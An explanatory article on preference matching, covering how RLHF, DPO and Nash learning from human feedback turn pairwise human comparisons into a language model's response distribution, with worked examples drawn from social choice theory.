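# Preference matching: training a language model to reproduce a distribution of human preferences

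## From human comparisons to a trained policy

A language model can give different answers to the same question each time it is asked. Preference matching requires the model to give each answer with a frequency equal to the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% prefer another, the model should give the first 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, instead of always giving the favourite. This requirement suits questions of taste and opinion, but makes much less sense for questions with one correct answer.

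Most of the mathematics goes back to 1959, when the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a theory of choice in which people pick among options at random, with odds that depend on how much they value each one. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) applied that theory to language models in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and coined the term preference matching. They argued that the standard way of training on human feedback favours majority opinion. In the extreme case, which they named preference collapse, minority preferences end up with almost no probability. They first circulated the work in 2024, and the Journal of the American Statistical Association later published it in a special issue on artificial intelligence, according to the University of Pennsylvania, where several of the team work.

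### Policies as distributions

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a distribution that depends on the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. So for any prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over responses y. Researchers call this distribution the policy, π(y|x), a term from reinforcement learning.

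Real policies cover a huge number of responses, but three are enough to show how the method works. Suppose the prompt is "What should I drink with breakfast?" and the only possible responses are coffee, tea and milk, which the policy should give probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These probabilities are the target distribution, π*.

It helps to have a measure of how spread out a policy is. Entropy does this job. It is the average of −log π(y), with natural logarithms throughout:

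H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

The target distribution has entropy 1.03. An even three-way split has 1.10, the most that three responses allow, and a policy that always answers "coffee" has 0. A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, expresses how far one distribution π is from another distribution ρ:

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ρ(y) )

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The always-coffee policy has a divergence of log(1/0.5) = 0.69 from the target. Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence infinite, because the always-coffee policy gives tea and milk zero probability.

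### From comparisons to rewards

Developers usually have comparisons between responses, not the target distribution itself. The model produces two responses to the same prompt and a human labeller marks the better one, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes. These judgments are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. They reflect the pairwise preference P(y ≻ y′), the share of people who prefer response y to response y′.

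The standard route from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) model. It attaches a single score to each response, the reward r(y), and assumes that

P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / ( exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)) )

where exp(r) is e raised to the power r. The formula is older than its name. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Luce's name joined theirs after his book of 1959.

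In the breakfast example, let each reward be the logarithm of the target probability: −0.69 for coffee, −1.20 for tea and −1.61 for milk. Exponentiating gives back 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the pairwise preferences are:

| Comparison | Calculation | Pairwise preference |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee over tea | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) | 0.625 |
| Coffee over milk | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) | 0.714 |
| Tea over milk | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) | 0.6 |

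The fraction depends only on the differences between rewards, because a constant added to all three cancels from the top and bottom. Adding 1.61, for example, gives rewards of 0.92, 0.41 and 0 without changing the fraction. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the constant also has no effect on the policy produced by the standard training described below.

The BTL model restricts which combinations of pairwise preferences are possible. The three drinks form three pairs but have only two independent reward gaps, so the first two pairwise preferences determine the third. The odds of coffee over tea are 0.625 to 0.375, or 5/3, and the odds of tea over milk are 3/2. Under the BTL model these odds multiply, so the odds of coffee over milk must be 5/2, which gives the probability of 0.714 in the table. If a survey found 0.8 instead, no set of rewards could fit all three preferences.

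To fit the rewards, developers train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. For each comparison with winner y_w and loser y_l, training tries to make the following loss small:

−log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The reward model is fitted by ordinary maximum likelihood. Suppose 1,000 labellers compare coffee with tea and 625 choose coffee. The total loss is smallest when σ of the reward gap equals 0.625, so the gap is log(5/3), or about 0.51. A well-fitted reward model therefore captures the size of each majority as well as its direction, and preference matching depends on the size.

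A policy, however, has to choose among all the responses and not just between two. The Plackett–Luce (PL) model extends the same idea to any number of options. The probability that a person picks y out of the whole set is

exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

with the sum running over every response y′ in the set. For the breakfast rewards this gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 again. Repeating the choice on whatever remains gives probabilities for complete rankings. The order coffee, tea, milk has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, because once coffee is gone tea beats milk 60% of the time.

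Luce derived this form from his Choice Axiom, under which removing options leaves the odds among the remaining ones unchanged. If there is no coffee, tea's share rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. The BTL formula is this rule applied to two options.

In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) derived the Choice Axiom from an older theory and one modest condition. In the older theory, each option has a fixed value plus some random noise, and people choose whichever option is highest at that moment. Suppose someone is offered either one cup each of coffee, tea and milk, or several identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the total chance of choosing coffee should be the same in both cases. Yellott proved that, within the older theory, this condition forces the noise to have one particular shape, from which the Choice Axiom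 follows.

The same paper shows that different theories of noise can agree on every pairwise comparison and still disagree about choices among three options. This can happen in a population where each person holds a fixed ranking. Some mixes of rankings have 60% of people putting coffee first, 20% tea and 20% milk, but still produce exactly the three pairwise preferences in the table. Pairwise data alone is not enough to distinguish this population from the one with shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which the PL model selects by assumption.

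### The standard training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the rewards into a policy. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, still describe it as the canonical approach. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers, which gives them the reference model, π_ref. They then fit a reward model to comparisons. Finally they adjust the policy to make this quantity as large as possible, on average over prompts:

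E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The first term is the expected reward of a response drawn from the policy. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves far from the reference model can get high scores for bad answers. The penalty also keeps some variety in the responses.

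How much the best policy's answers vary depends on β. For example, the rewards might be 0.92, 0.41 and 0, with a reference model that gives each drink a probability of one third. At β = 0.1, always answering "coffee" scores 0.81 on this objective, while the target distribution scores 0.57. At β = 1, the target distribution scores higher, at 0.51 against −0.18 for always answering "coffee". The best policy also depends on the reference model, and there is no particular reason to expect that model to reflect what people prefer.

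Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It uses a formula linking rewards to the best policy under the RLHF objective, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons with a loss much like the one used to train reward models.

### Preferences as a game

Rewards are single numbers, so they always put responses in an order, but majority preferences can form a cycle. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each other response. In the breakfast example coffee is one, with 62.5% against tea and 71.4% against milk. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with no Condorcet winner. A version with drinks has three equally large groups. The first prefers tea to coffee, the second prefers coffee to milk, and the third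 prefers milk to tea. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs and splits evenly on them. Tea then beats coffee by two thirds to one third, and coffee beats milk and milk beats tea by the same margin.

No reward function can reproduce a cycle like this. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that cycles are the only obstacle to representing majorities by rewards. They also proved that, in a broad random model of how at least three labellers rank responses, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty very quickly as the number of responses grows. This result is about a model of rankings, not measurements of real labellers, but language models have so many possible responses that it gives some reason to want a method that can cope with cycles. The BTL model also has to match the size of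 each majority, which is harder than only representing which response the majority prefers.

Munos and colleagues proposed an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), that doesn't use a reward. A preference model takes in two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y′) directly, and training then treats the choice of a policy as a game. Two players each pick a policy, and each policy produces a response. The first player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response, and the second player's payoff is 1 minus that probability. Subtracting ½ from each payoff makes the game zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

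A Nash solution is a policy that does best against its worst-case opponent:

max over π, min over π′, of E[ P(y ≻ y′) ], with y drawn from π and y′ from π′

In rock-paper-scissors, the Nash solution is to play each move a third of the time, because an opponent can exploit any other mix. NLHF trains towards the Nash solution of the preference game, a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy, as Cai, Zhao and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026). In practice, Munos and colleagues add KL penalties that keep both players close to the reference model, which give the game exactly one solution.

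For the three equal groups, the Nash solution without penalties gives coffee, tea and milk a probability of one third each. If the first group shrinks to 30% and the others grow to 35%, the probabilities shift slightly to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Maximising a BTL reward on the same population gives coffee every time, and a small change in the other direction would give tea every time. Munos and colleagues take this as evidence that the Nash solution better reflects a diverse population, which it clearly does in this example.

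Unlike this example, the original breakfast example has no cycle. When a Condorcet winner exists, the Nash solution of the unpenalised game is to give that response with probability 1. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this property Condorcet consistency. Coffee beats both tea and milk, so the policy always answers "coffee", although half the people in the target distribution prefer something else.

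## What it means to match, and why ranking well is not enough

Preference matching rules out the policy of always answering "coffee", because it fixes the probability of every response. Xiao and colleagues call a policy preference matching if, for any prompt x,

π(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′))

where the sum runs over all possible responses y′. The right-hand side is the Plackett–Luce formula, which described how people choose. Here it becomes a requirement on the model, so with the breakfast rewards the policy has to be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

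Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer, where the response depends on opinion or taste. If 5% of labellers think that 7 × 8 is 54, there is no reason for a model to give that answer 5% of the time. They also point out that a reward model may generalise badly to some prompts, and a policy that matched it there would reproduce its errors. The definition doesn't include a test for which prompts count, so it is unclear how to treat a question like "How much coffee should I drink?", which is partly about health and partly about taste.

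### Matching as a set of ratios

The sum in the definition is a problem in practice. OPT-1.3B, one of the models that Xiao and colleagues trained, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion possible responses of just two tokens. Nobody can add up the terms for responses of ordinary length. But dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes the sum, and taking logarithms gives

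log( π(y) / π(y′) ) = r(y) − r(y′) = log( P(y ≻ y′) / P(y′ ≻ y) )

The last expression is the log-odds of the human preference. For coffee against tea it is log(5/3), or 0.51. Suppose someone asks the model the breakfast question many times and keeps only the coffee and tea answers. If the policy matches, 62.5% of those answers are coffee, the same as the share of people who prefer coffee to tea.

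With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but n − 1 ratios are enough to fix the whole policy. If coffee is 5/3 as likely as tea, and tea is 3/2 as likely as milk, the only probabilities with those ratios that add up to 1 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The remaining pair matches automatically, because odds multiply under the BTL model. Shi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody yet knew how to generalise the definition to preferences that don't fit the BTL model.

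### Order, range and exact probabilities

Two requirements are weaker than matching. One is to rank the responses correctly, so that a more popular response always has a higher probability. The other is to give some probability to every response that people want. The table shows which of five policies for the breakfast question meet each requirement, and which achieve matching.

| Coffee, tea, milk | Right order | Every drink possible | Matches |
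|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | No (tea and milk tie) | No | No |
| 0.98, 0.02, 0 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.98, 0.015, 0.005 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A policy can meet either weak requirement without the other, and it can meet both and still be far from the target. The policy (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) ranks the drinks as the target does, but its KL divergence from the target is 0.60, not much better than the 0.69 of always answering "coffee". Anyone who inferred people's preferences from this policy would conclude that 98.5% of people prefer coffee to tea.

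Work on game-based training often uses a version of the "every drink possible" requirement. Shi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both examine when the Nash solution is a mixed strategy, which gives positive probability to more than one response. Liu and colleagues note that, if there are no ties, a mixed solution always includes at least three responses, so a question with only two possible answers never has one. If people split 70/30, the Nash solution always gives the more popular answer.

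Rewards can also have the right order and the wrong sizes. Applying any strictly increasing function to the rewards preserves their order, but it preserves the matching policy only if the function adds the same constant to every reward. Multiplying the breakfast rewards by 10 changes the policy to 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001. Replacing them with 3, 2 and 1 changes it to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Liu and colleagues say that a reward model captures a preference if it gives the majority's choice the higher reward, and both altered sets of rewards pass that test. Their impossibility result about cycles is stronger because the test is so easy, but passing it is very little evidence that a reward is good enough for matching.

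Xiao and colleagues use a nearly even split to show how maximising reward can discard minority preferences. Suppose 51% of labellers prefer response A to response B, and the reward model learns this perfectly. The reward gap is log(51/49), or 0.04. A policy that maximises expected reward with no penalty gives A every time, because any probability on B lowers the average slightly. The 49% who prefer B therefore never get it. If two labellers in every hundred changed their minds, this policy would switch from always A to always B, whereas a matching policy would only lower A's probability from 0.51 to 0.49. Disagreement is common even among trained labellers, with rates of 37% and 23% in two earlier projects that Xiao and colleagues cite.

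### The conflict with Condorcet winners

A training method is Condorcet consistent if it always gives the Condorcet winner when there is one. This reasonable-sounding property is incompatible with matching whenever the BTL model holds and no two responses have the same reward.

To see why, let y₁ be the response with the highest reward. For any other response y, the pairwise preference is

P(y₁ ≻ y) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(r(y₁) − r(y)) ) )

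The reward gap is positive, so the exponential is below 1 and the probability is above one half. A majority therefore prefers y₁ to each other response, so y₁ is a Condorcet winner. There can't be another, because two winners would each have to beat the other. A Condorcet-consistent method has to give y₁ with probability 1, so it can't also match preferences. A matching policy has to give y₁ with probability exp(r(y₁)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), which is below 1 because every other response adds a positive term to the sum.

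With many responses, a matching policy and a Condorcet-consistent method can differ greatly. Suppose there are 100 responses, and exp(r) is 1.1 for one of them and very close to 1 for the rest. That response beats each of the others only about 52% of the time. A matching policy outputs it about 1.1% of the time, while a Condorcet-consistent method always outputs it.

Shi and colleagues conclude that neither standard RLHF nor NLHF fully accounts for the diversity of preferences, even when the BTL model is correct. The argument above covers the versions without KL penalties. Adding a KL penalty does spread the policy out, but it moves the policy towards the reference model.

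This is consistent with the earlier result that majority cycles are almost certain when there are many responses. Liu and colleagues proved that result for a fixed panel of labellers, each of whom draws one complete ranking at random. In their setup, the shares in the whole population follow the BTL model, so the population has a winner unless the top responses tie, but a small panel's votes can form a cycle by chance. With three labellers, the probability that the panel has a Condorcet winner falls roughly as 1/√n as the number of responses n grows. When the panel has no such winner, the Nash solution mixes several responses, but the mixture need not equal the population's shares.

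### What ranking accuracy measures

Many preference-training methods aim to rank responses in the right order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines ranking accuracy as the share of comparisons in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one.

Chen and colleagues distinguish ranking accuracy from reward accuracy, which for a DPO model tests whether the preferred response gained more probability than the rejected one relative to the reference model. Suppose training raises the preferred response's probability from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers the rejected one's from 0.20 to 0.10. This pair counts as correct under reward accuracy, because the preferred response's probability tripled while the other's halved, but as wrong under ranking accuracy, because the model still gives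 the rejected response more often. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, since users get samples from the policy.

Even so, ranking accuracy can't distinguish a policy that matches human preferences from one that almost always picks the favourite. The policies (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) rank the three breakfasts in the same order. If individual labellers judge each pair equally often, both policies agree with them 65% of the time, which is the average size of the three majorities.

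The most common test, win rate, is worse for this purpose. It measures how often people (or another model) prefer a model's responses to those of a baseline. A collapsed policy that always answers "coffee" wins 58% of the time against the matching policy, counting two identical answers as half a win. A developer who chose between them by win rate would therefore pick the collapsed policy.

Chen and colleagues found that the tuned models of the time often failed even to rank the preferred response above the other. Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Zephyr 7B DPO and others scored below 60% on a range of common preference datasets. On one dataset, Zephyr ranked only 42% of pairs correctly, whereas perfect training would have given a median score of 99% across the values of β they considered. Length may account for some of the shortfall, because long responses tend to have low probabilities and the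 preferred response is usually the longer one. Adjusting for length raised Zephyr's score to 54%, still far below the adjusted ideal of 98%.

### Whether training guarantees the right order

Training can't easily minimise ranking errors directly. The error on a pair jumps from 0 to 1 when the two scores cross and is flat everywhere else, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the model. Developers instead minimise a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss that reward models and DPO use. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) proved that, for neural networks without further constraints, getting close to the best possible value of a standard substitute loss gives no meaningful guarantee of getting close to the best possible ranking.

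The proof relies on pairs of responses that every available model scores almost identically, such as near-synonyms. Suppose everyone prefers "Have some coffee" to "Have a coffee", but no available model can separate their scores by more than 0.001. A model that gives them equal scores has a logistic loss of log 2, or 0.6931, while the best available model has a loss of 0.6926. Their losses differ by only 0.0005, but the best model ranks the pair correctly and the other has an error of 100%, because the proof counts a tie as a mistake. With even more similar responses, the difference in loss can be arbitrarily small.

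The abstract of *Mind the Gap* states the result more strongly, saying that minimising the loss "to zero" can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. The theorem concerns how close the loss gets to the lowest value the models can reach, which is about 0.69 in this example. A logistic loss of zero would guarantee the right order, because every wrongly ranked pair contributes at least log 2. The theorem also describes a worst case, and confusing two near-synonyms usually does little harm.

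An exception in the same paper is more relevant to matching. If the data consist of finitely many comparisons with consistent labels, and the model can order them all correctly, training can keep scaling up the model's logits (its scores before they become probabilities). The loss falls to zero and the ranking is perfect, but in the limit the policy gives the winner probability 1 and the loser probability 0.

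Most preference datasets either have a single labeller per comparison or publish only the overall verdict, so a label can look unanimous when opinion is divided. Chen and colleagues warn against treating one person's preference as though it were certain. If people are split 51/49 on a question, a single vote records only one winner, and training to zero loss on that vote makes the model predict a 100/0 split, which would be accurate only if everyone agreed.

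Mohri and Zhong's remedy also moves the model away from matching. They add a margin to the loss, which penalises the model unless the preferred response is ahead by some minimum amount. Any margin of this kind exaggerates majorities. For coffee and tea, a margin of 1 raises the reward gap that minimises the loss from 0.51 to 0.91, turning a 62.5% majority into 71%. Their full method, SA-DPO, uses smaller margins for similar responses. It won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons of output quality and may well be a better way to get the order right.

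### Two idealising assumptions

In their proofs about matching, Xiao and colleagues assume that, for any prompt, some setting of the model's weights produces any given probability distribution over responses. They also assume that training finds the global optimum, the policy that scores highest on the objective. Under these assumptions, they can ignore the network and treat training as choosing the response probabilities for each prompt separately to maximize the objective.

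Real networks don't satisfy either assumption exactly. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that improves the match on one prompt can worsen it on another. Mohri and Zhong's near-synonym argument starts from nearly the opposite of the first assumption. If no available model can separate two responses by more than a tiny amount, then none can match a population that strongly prefers one response.

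The assumptions still help identify the cause of a failure. If the best policy under an objective doesn't match the target even in these ideal conditions, the fault lies in the objective, and a bigger network or a better optimiser will only get closer to the wrong policy.

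## Which distribution should be the target

When preferences fit the BTL model exactly, they determine the matching policy completely. An exact fit is unlikely, and without one no policy has the right ratio of probabilities for every pair of responses. Someone then has to choose another target for the policy, and the main candidates can be very different.

### Three candidates

Suppose a town asks what to do about its speed limit, and the possible responses are to lower it (A), keep it (B) or raise it (C). Sixty percent of the residents rank these A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them C, B, A.

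One possible target is the share of people who put each response first, which here is 60% for A, 0% for B and 40% for C. Matching these shares is equivalent to picking a resident at random and giving that person's favourite answer. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, this rule is called random dictatorship.

Another possible target is the softmax of a fitted reward. Softmax is the usual name for the operation in the PL formula: exponentiate each reward and divide by the total. In this town 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. Under the BTL model, the preferences for A over B and B over C would imply that 69% prefer A to C, so no rewards fit all three. Maximum likelihood finds a compromise in which each response wins as often overall as it does in the data. A wins 0.6 of its comparisons with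 B and 0.6 of those with C, which makes 1.2. By symmetry the rewards are d for A, 0 for B and −d for C, so d has to satisfy

σ(d) + σ(2d) = 1.2

The solution is about 0.27, so the softmax gives A 43%, B 33% and C 25%, after rounding. B gets about a third of the answers although it is nobody's favourite.

A developer could also divide the population into groups, find a distribution for each group and average the distributions, weighted by group size. The result depends on how the population is divided. If everyone within each group has the same ranking, the average is 60/0/40 again. If the whole town counts as one group, the fitted reward gives 43/33/25 again. Grouping residents by age, or by whether they own a car, could give a different result.

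The Nash solution without penalties gives A every time, because a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C.

B does well under reward fitting because it has a high average win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews a result that goes back to Zermelo: with enough comparisons, a reward model that can give every response any score will rank responses by their average win rate. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, ranks candidates in the same way. It favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some people love and others dislike, and its critics complain that this rewards blandness. But B is nobody's last choice, and a town that has to set one speed limit might reasonably choose a similar compromise. A language model doesn't have to give everybody the same answer, so there is less reason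 for it to produce a compromise.

The top response in the Borda ordering can also differ from the majority's first choice. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), two out of five people rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the majority's first choice, but red has seven pairwise wins to blue's six, because everyone prefers red to green. Fitting BTL rewards to these five people and taking the softmax gives red 51%, blue 38% and green 11%, while the first-choice shares are red 40%, blue 60% and green 0%.

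### What comparisons leave open

First-choice shares are easy to explain, but developers can't work them out from pairwise preferences, even with unlimited data. In a second town, 20% of people rank A first, B second and C third, and the other 80% are spread evenly over all six possible rankings. That 80% splits 50/50 on every pair, so the share of the town that prefers A to B is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.6 for A over C and for B over C, as in the first town. But A is the first choice of 0.2 + 0.8/3, or 47%, and B and C are each the first choice of 27%.

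In a third town, 20% of people rank A, B, C, 40% rank A, C, B and 40% rank B, C, A. The pairwise preferences are again 0.6, but now B is the favourite of 40% of people and C is the favourite of nobody.

| | First town | Second town | Third town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pairwise preference (A over B, A over C, B over C) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First-choice shares of A, B, C (%) | 60, 0, 40 | 47, 27, 27 | 60, 40, 0 |
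| Softmax of the fitted reward (%) | 43, 33, 25 | 43, 33, 25 | 43, 33, 25 |
| Condorcet winner every time (%) | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |

A method that uses only the pairwise preferences has to produce the same policy for all three towns, so it can match the first-choice shares of at most one town. The same problem arises when preferences fit the BTL model, as Yellott's work showed for the breakfast drinks.

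Asking people for their favourite of the three would distinguish the towns. Asking each person for two comparisons would too, because nobody in the first town prefers B to both A and C, while 27% of the second town and 40% of the third do. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under suitable assumptions about how people differ, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole mix of opinion, and questions that ask for the best of three responses do nearly as well.

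Some developers already collect this information. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's description of a procedure in which labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. However, developers often break such rankings into separate pairs before fitting the reward, which loses track of which choices came from the same person. Labellers also cannot choose a favourite from everything a language model could write, so the measured shares depend on which responses they happened to see.

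### Getting close to first-choice shares

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, take first-choice shares as the ideal and work out how close a method can get to them with comparisons alone. They call their approach population-proportional alignment. It relies on the fact that comparisons limit the shares without determining them. Everyone whose favourite is B prefers B to A. Only 40% of each town prefers B to A, so B can be the favourite of at most 40%. In general, the first-choice share of a response y can't exceed

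u(y) = the smallest value of P(y ≻ y′) over all other responses y′

For the three towns, u is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.4 for C. These limits add up to 1.4, so they can't all be the true shares. Kim and colleagues divide each one by the total:

π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(y′)

The resulting policy produces A 43% of the time, B 29% and C 29%. Every response gets at least 1/1.4, or 71%, of its first-choice share, whichever town the comparisons came from. In the first town, A gets 43% instead of 60%, and C gets 29% instead of 40%. B gets 29% instead of 0%, because the guarantee sets only a minimum share for each response.

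Kim and colleagues judge methods by four axioms, which in social choice theory are properties that a good rule should have. Monotonicity means that moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability. Pareto efficiency means that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred one gets at least as much probability. Population-proportional alignment means that each response's probability is at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Population-bounded manipulability limits how much probability a group can gain for its favourite response by misreporting its preferences. Random dictatorship satisfies all four axioms but needs information that comparisons don't contain. Maximising a fitted reward with no penalty violates the last two axioms, and the Nash solution violates those two and monotonicity. Kim and colleagues prove that their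 policy satisfies all four.

It still leaves people some reason to lie. If C's supporters in the first town report the ranking C, A, B instead of C, B, A, everyone appears to prefer A to B. The limit for B then drops to zero and the policy becomes 60/0/40. The lie raises C from 29% to 40%, the group's true share. This is also the most that any lie could win the group under the bound that Kim and colleagues prove. Their worst-case bound for a group with share w is (1 + w)/2. Lying can help a group much more under pure reward maximisation. In one of their examples, a group of 45% falsely ranks its favourite's main rival last, and the favourite goes from never appearing to always appearing.

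The proportionality guarantee gets weaker as the number of responses grows. Suppose there are n responses and people split 50/50 on every pair. Any policy gives at least one response a probability of 1/n or less. But half the population could rank that response first, with the other half holding the exact reverse ranking, so its share would be 1/2. A method that uses only comparisons therefore cannot guarantee every response more than 2/n of its share. This limit is 67% for three responses and 0.2% for 1,000.

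The guarantee is much stronger when few responses are serious contenders, and a developer can calculate it from the data by adding up the limits. If all but two of the responses each have an alternative that everyone prefers, the policy matches the first-choice shares exactly. In the example of five people choosing colours, everyone prefers red to green, so the policy gives red 40%, blue 60% and green nothing.

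No method can satisfy both population-proportional alignment and Condorcet consistency. In the first town, a Condorcet-consistent method never gives C, even though 40% of people want it. Kim and colleagues offer a compromise that gives each response y a probability proportional to u(y) exp(s u(y)), where s is adjustable. At s = 0 this is the proportional policy. As s grows, the probability moves towards the response with the highest limit, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. For the three towns, s = 10 gives A 85% of the answers and the others 8% each.

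They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. With s = 0, the worst-treated film still got 49% of its first-choice share, averaged over 50 runs. This was well above the guaranteed minimum of 26%, which follows from the limits adding up to about 3.8. Under both reward maximisation and the Nash solution, the worst-treated film got nothing. The trade-off was that the proportional policy had a lower win rate against random picks, 60% compared with 78% and 77% for the other two.

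The results with language models were less impressive. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer questions about which of ten colours people prefer, using comparisons from 1,000 simulated people. The model gave the most under-represented colour 8.8% as often as the target required, against 0.0% under DPO. They also trained on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 making the comparisons and sorting the responses into groups. When the groups differed in style, the most under-represented group got 50% of its target share, against 38% under DPO. When they differed in expertise, the figures were 14% and 13%. Kim and colleagues say that sorting errors make these results less clear, and that measuring proportionality in language models remains an open problem.

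### Extending the definition beyond the BTL model

Xiao, Shi and colleagues start from the BTL definition of matching, rather than from first choices, and try to extend it. They propose three requirements and keep the name "preference matching" for the least demanding one, which requires the policy to equal the distribution that has the right ratio for every pair, if one exists. Such a distribution exists exactly when the preferences fit the BTL model. In the three towns they don't, so this requirement does not restrict the policy for any of them.

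It also does not apply to majority cycles, the only obstacle Liu and colleagues found to representing majorities by rewards. If there are no cycles or ties, each response's reward can be the number of other responses it beats. The towns have no cycle, but they still have no matching distribution.

Checking the responses three at a time is enough to find out whether a population has any cycle. Suppose W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W. If Y beats W, then W, X and Y form a cycle. Otherwise W beats Y, and W, Y and Z form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings over three responses produced a cycle. That figure treats every mix as equally likely, which isn't true of real opinion, but the number of chances for a cycle grows quickly with the number of responses. Ten responses contain 120 sets of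 three, and 100 contain 161,700. The earlier result about panels of labellers shows that the chance of avoiding every cycle falls at least exponentially with the number of responses, provided that the PL weights behind the rankings stay within fixed limits.

The second requirement, preference equivalence, covers some of these cycles. Two responses that play the same role in a population must get the same probability. Suppose three equal groups rank the breakfast drinks coffee, tea, milk; tea, milk, coffee; and milk, coffee, tea. Replacing coffee with tea, tea with milk and milk with coffee throughout produces the same three rankings, so each drink should get a third. However, the formal definition in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* is too loose. It treats two responses as equivalent if, after they are swapped, some renaming restores the original population. Swapping them back always does this,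 so the definition, taken literally, would make every pair of responses equivalent and force every policy to be uniform. The sensible version requires a renaming that replaces one response with the other and leaves the population's rankings unchanged, as in the drinks example. That version gives no guidance for less symmetrical populations, including all three towns.

The most ambitious requirement is group preference matching. It divides people into groups whose preferences fit the BTL model and averages the groups' matching distributions, weighted by group size. Such a division always exists, because each person can be their own group, and a single person's ranking fits the model as a limiting case in which the favourite's probability approaches 1. With these one-person groups, the average gives each response a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first.

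Xiao, Shi and colleagues also give a proof that every valid division leads to the same target. The proof assumes that a group's matching distribution is the average of its members' distributions, which is not true in general. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. The whole population splits 50/50 on every pair, which fits the BTL model with equal rewards, so its matching distribution gives each response a probability of one third. Dividing the population by ranking and averaging the two groups' distributions gives A and C a probability of one half each and B zero.

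Requiring one-person groups would make the target unique, but it would conflict with preference matching, which requires probabilities of one third for this population. No method could satisfy both requirements, although Xiao, Shi and colleagues hope that future methods will meet all three. In practice, they suggest approximating the target by first-choice shares, which can't be estimated from pairwise comparisons alone. So there is still no agreed target for preferences that don't fit the BTL model.

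Xiao, Shi and colleagues also report that RLHF satisfies preference matching and preference equivalence, but by RLHF they mean fitting a reward and taking its softmax. This definition explains the apparent conflict with the earlier work on preference collapse. If the preferences fit the BTL model, maximum likelihood recovers the right rewards and the softmax is the matching distribution. Responses with the same role also get the same reward. But developers then train a policy, so users of a model trained with RLHF don't get samples from this softmax. In an appendix, Xiao, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that standard policy training, with its KL penalty towards the reference model, need not preserve the distribution. Their result therefore shows that the reward model contains the information needed for matching, but it doesn't show that the trained policy matches.

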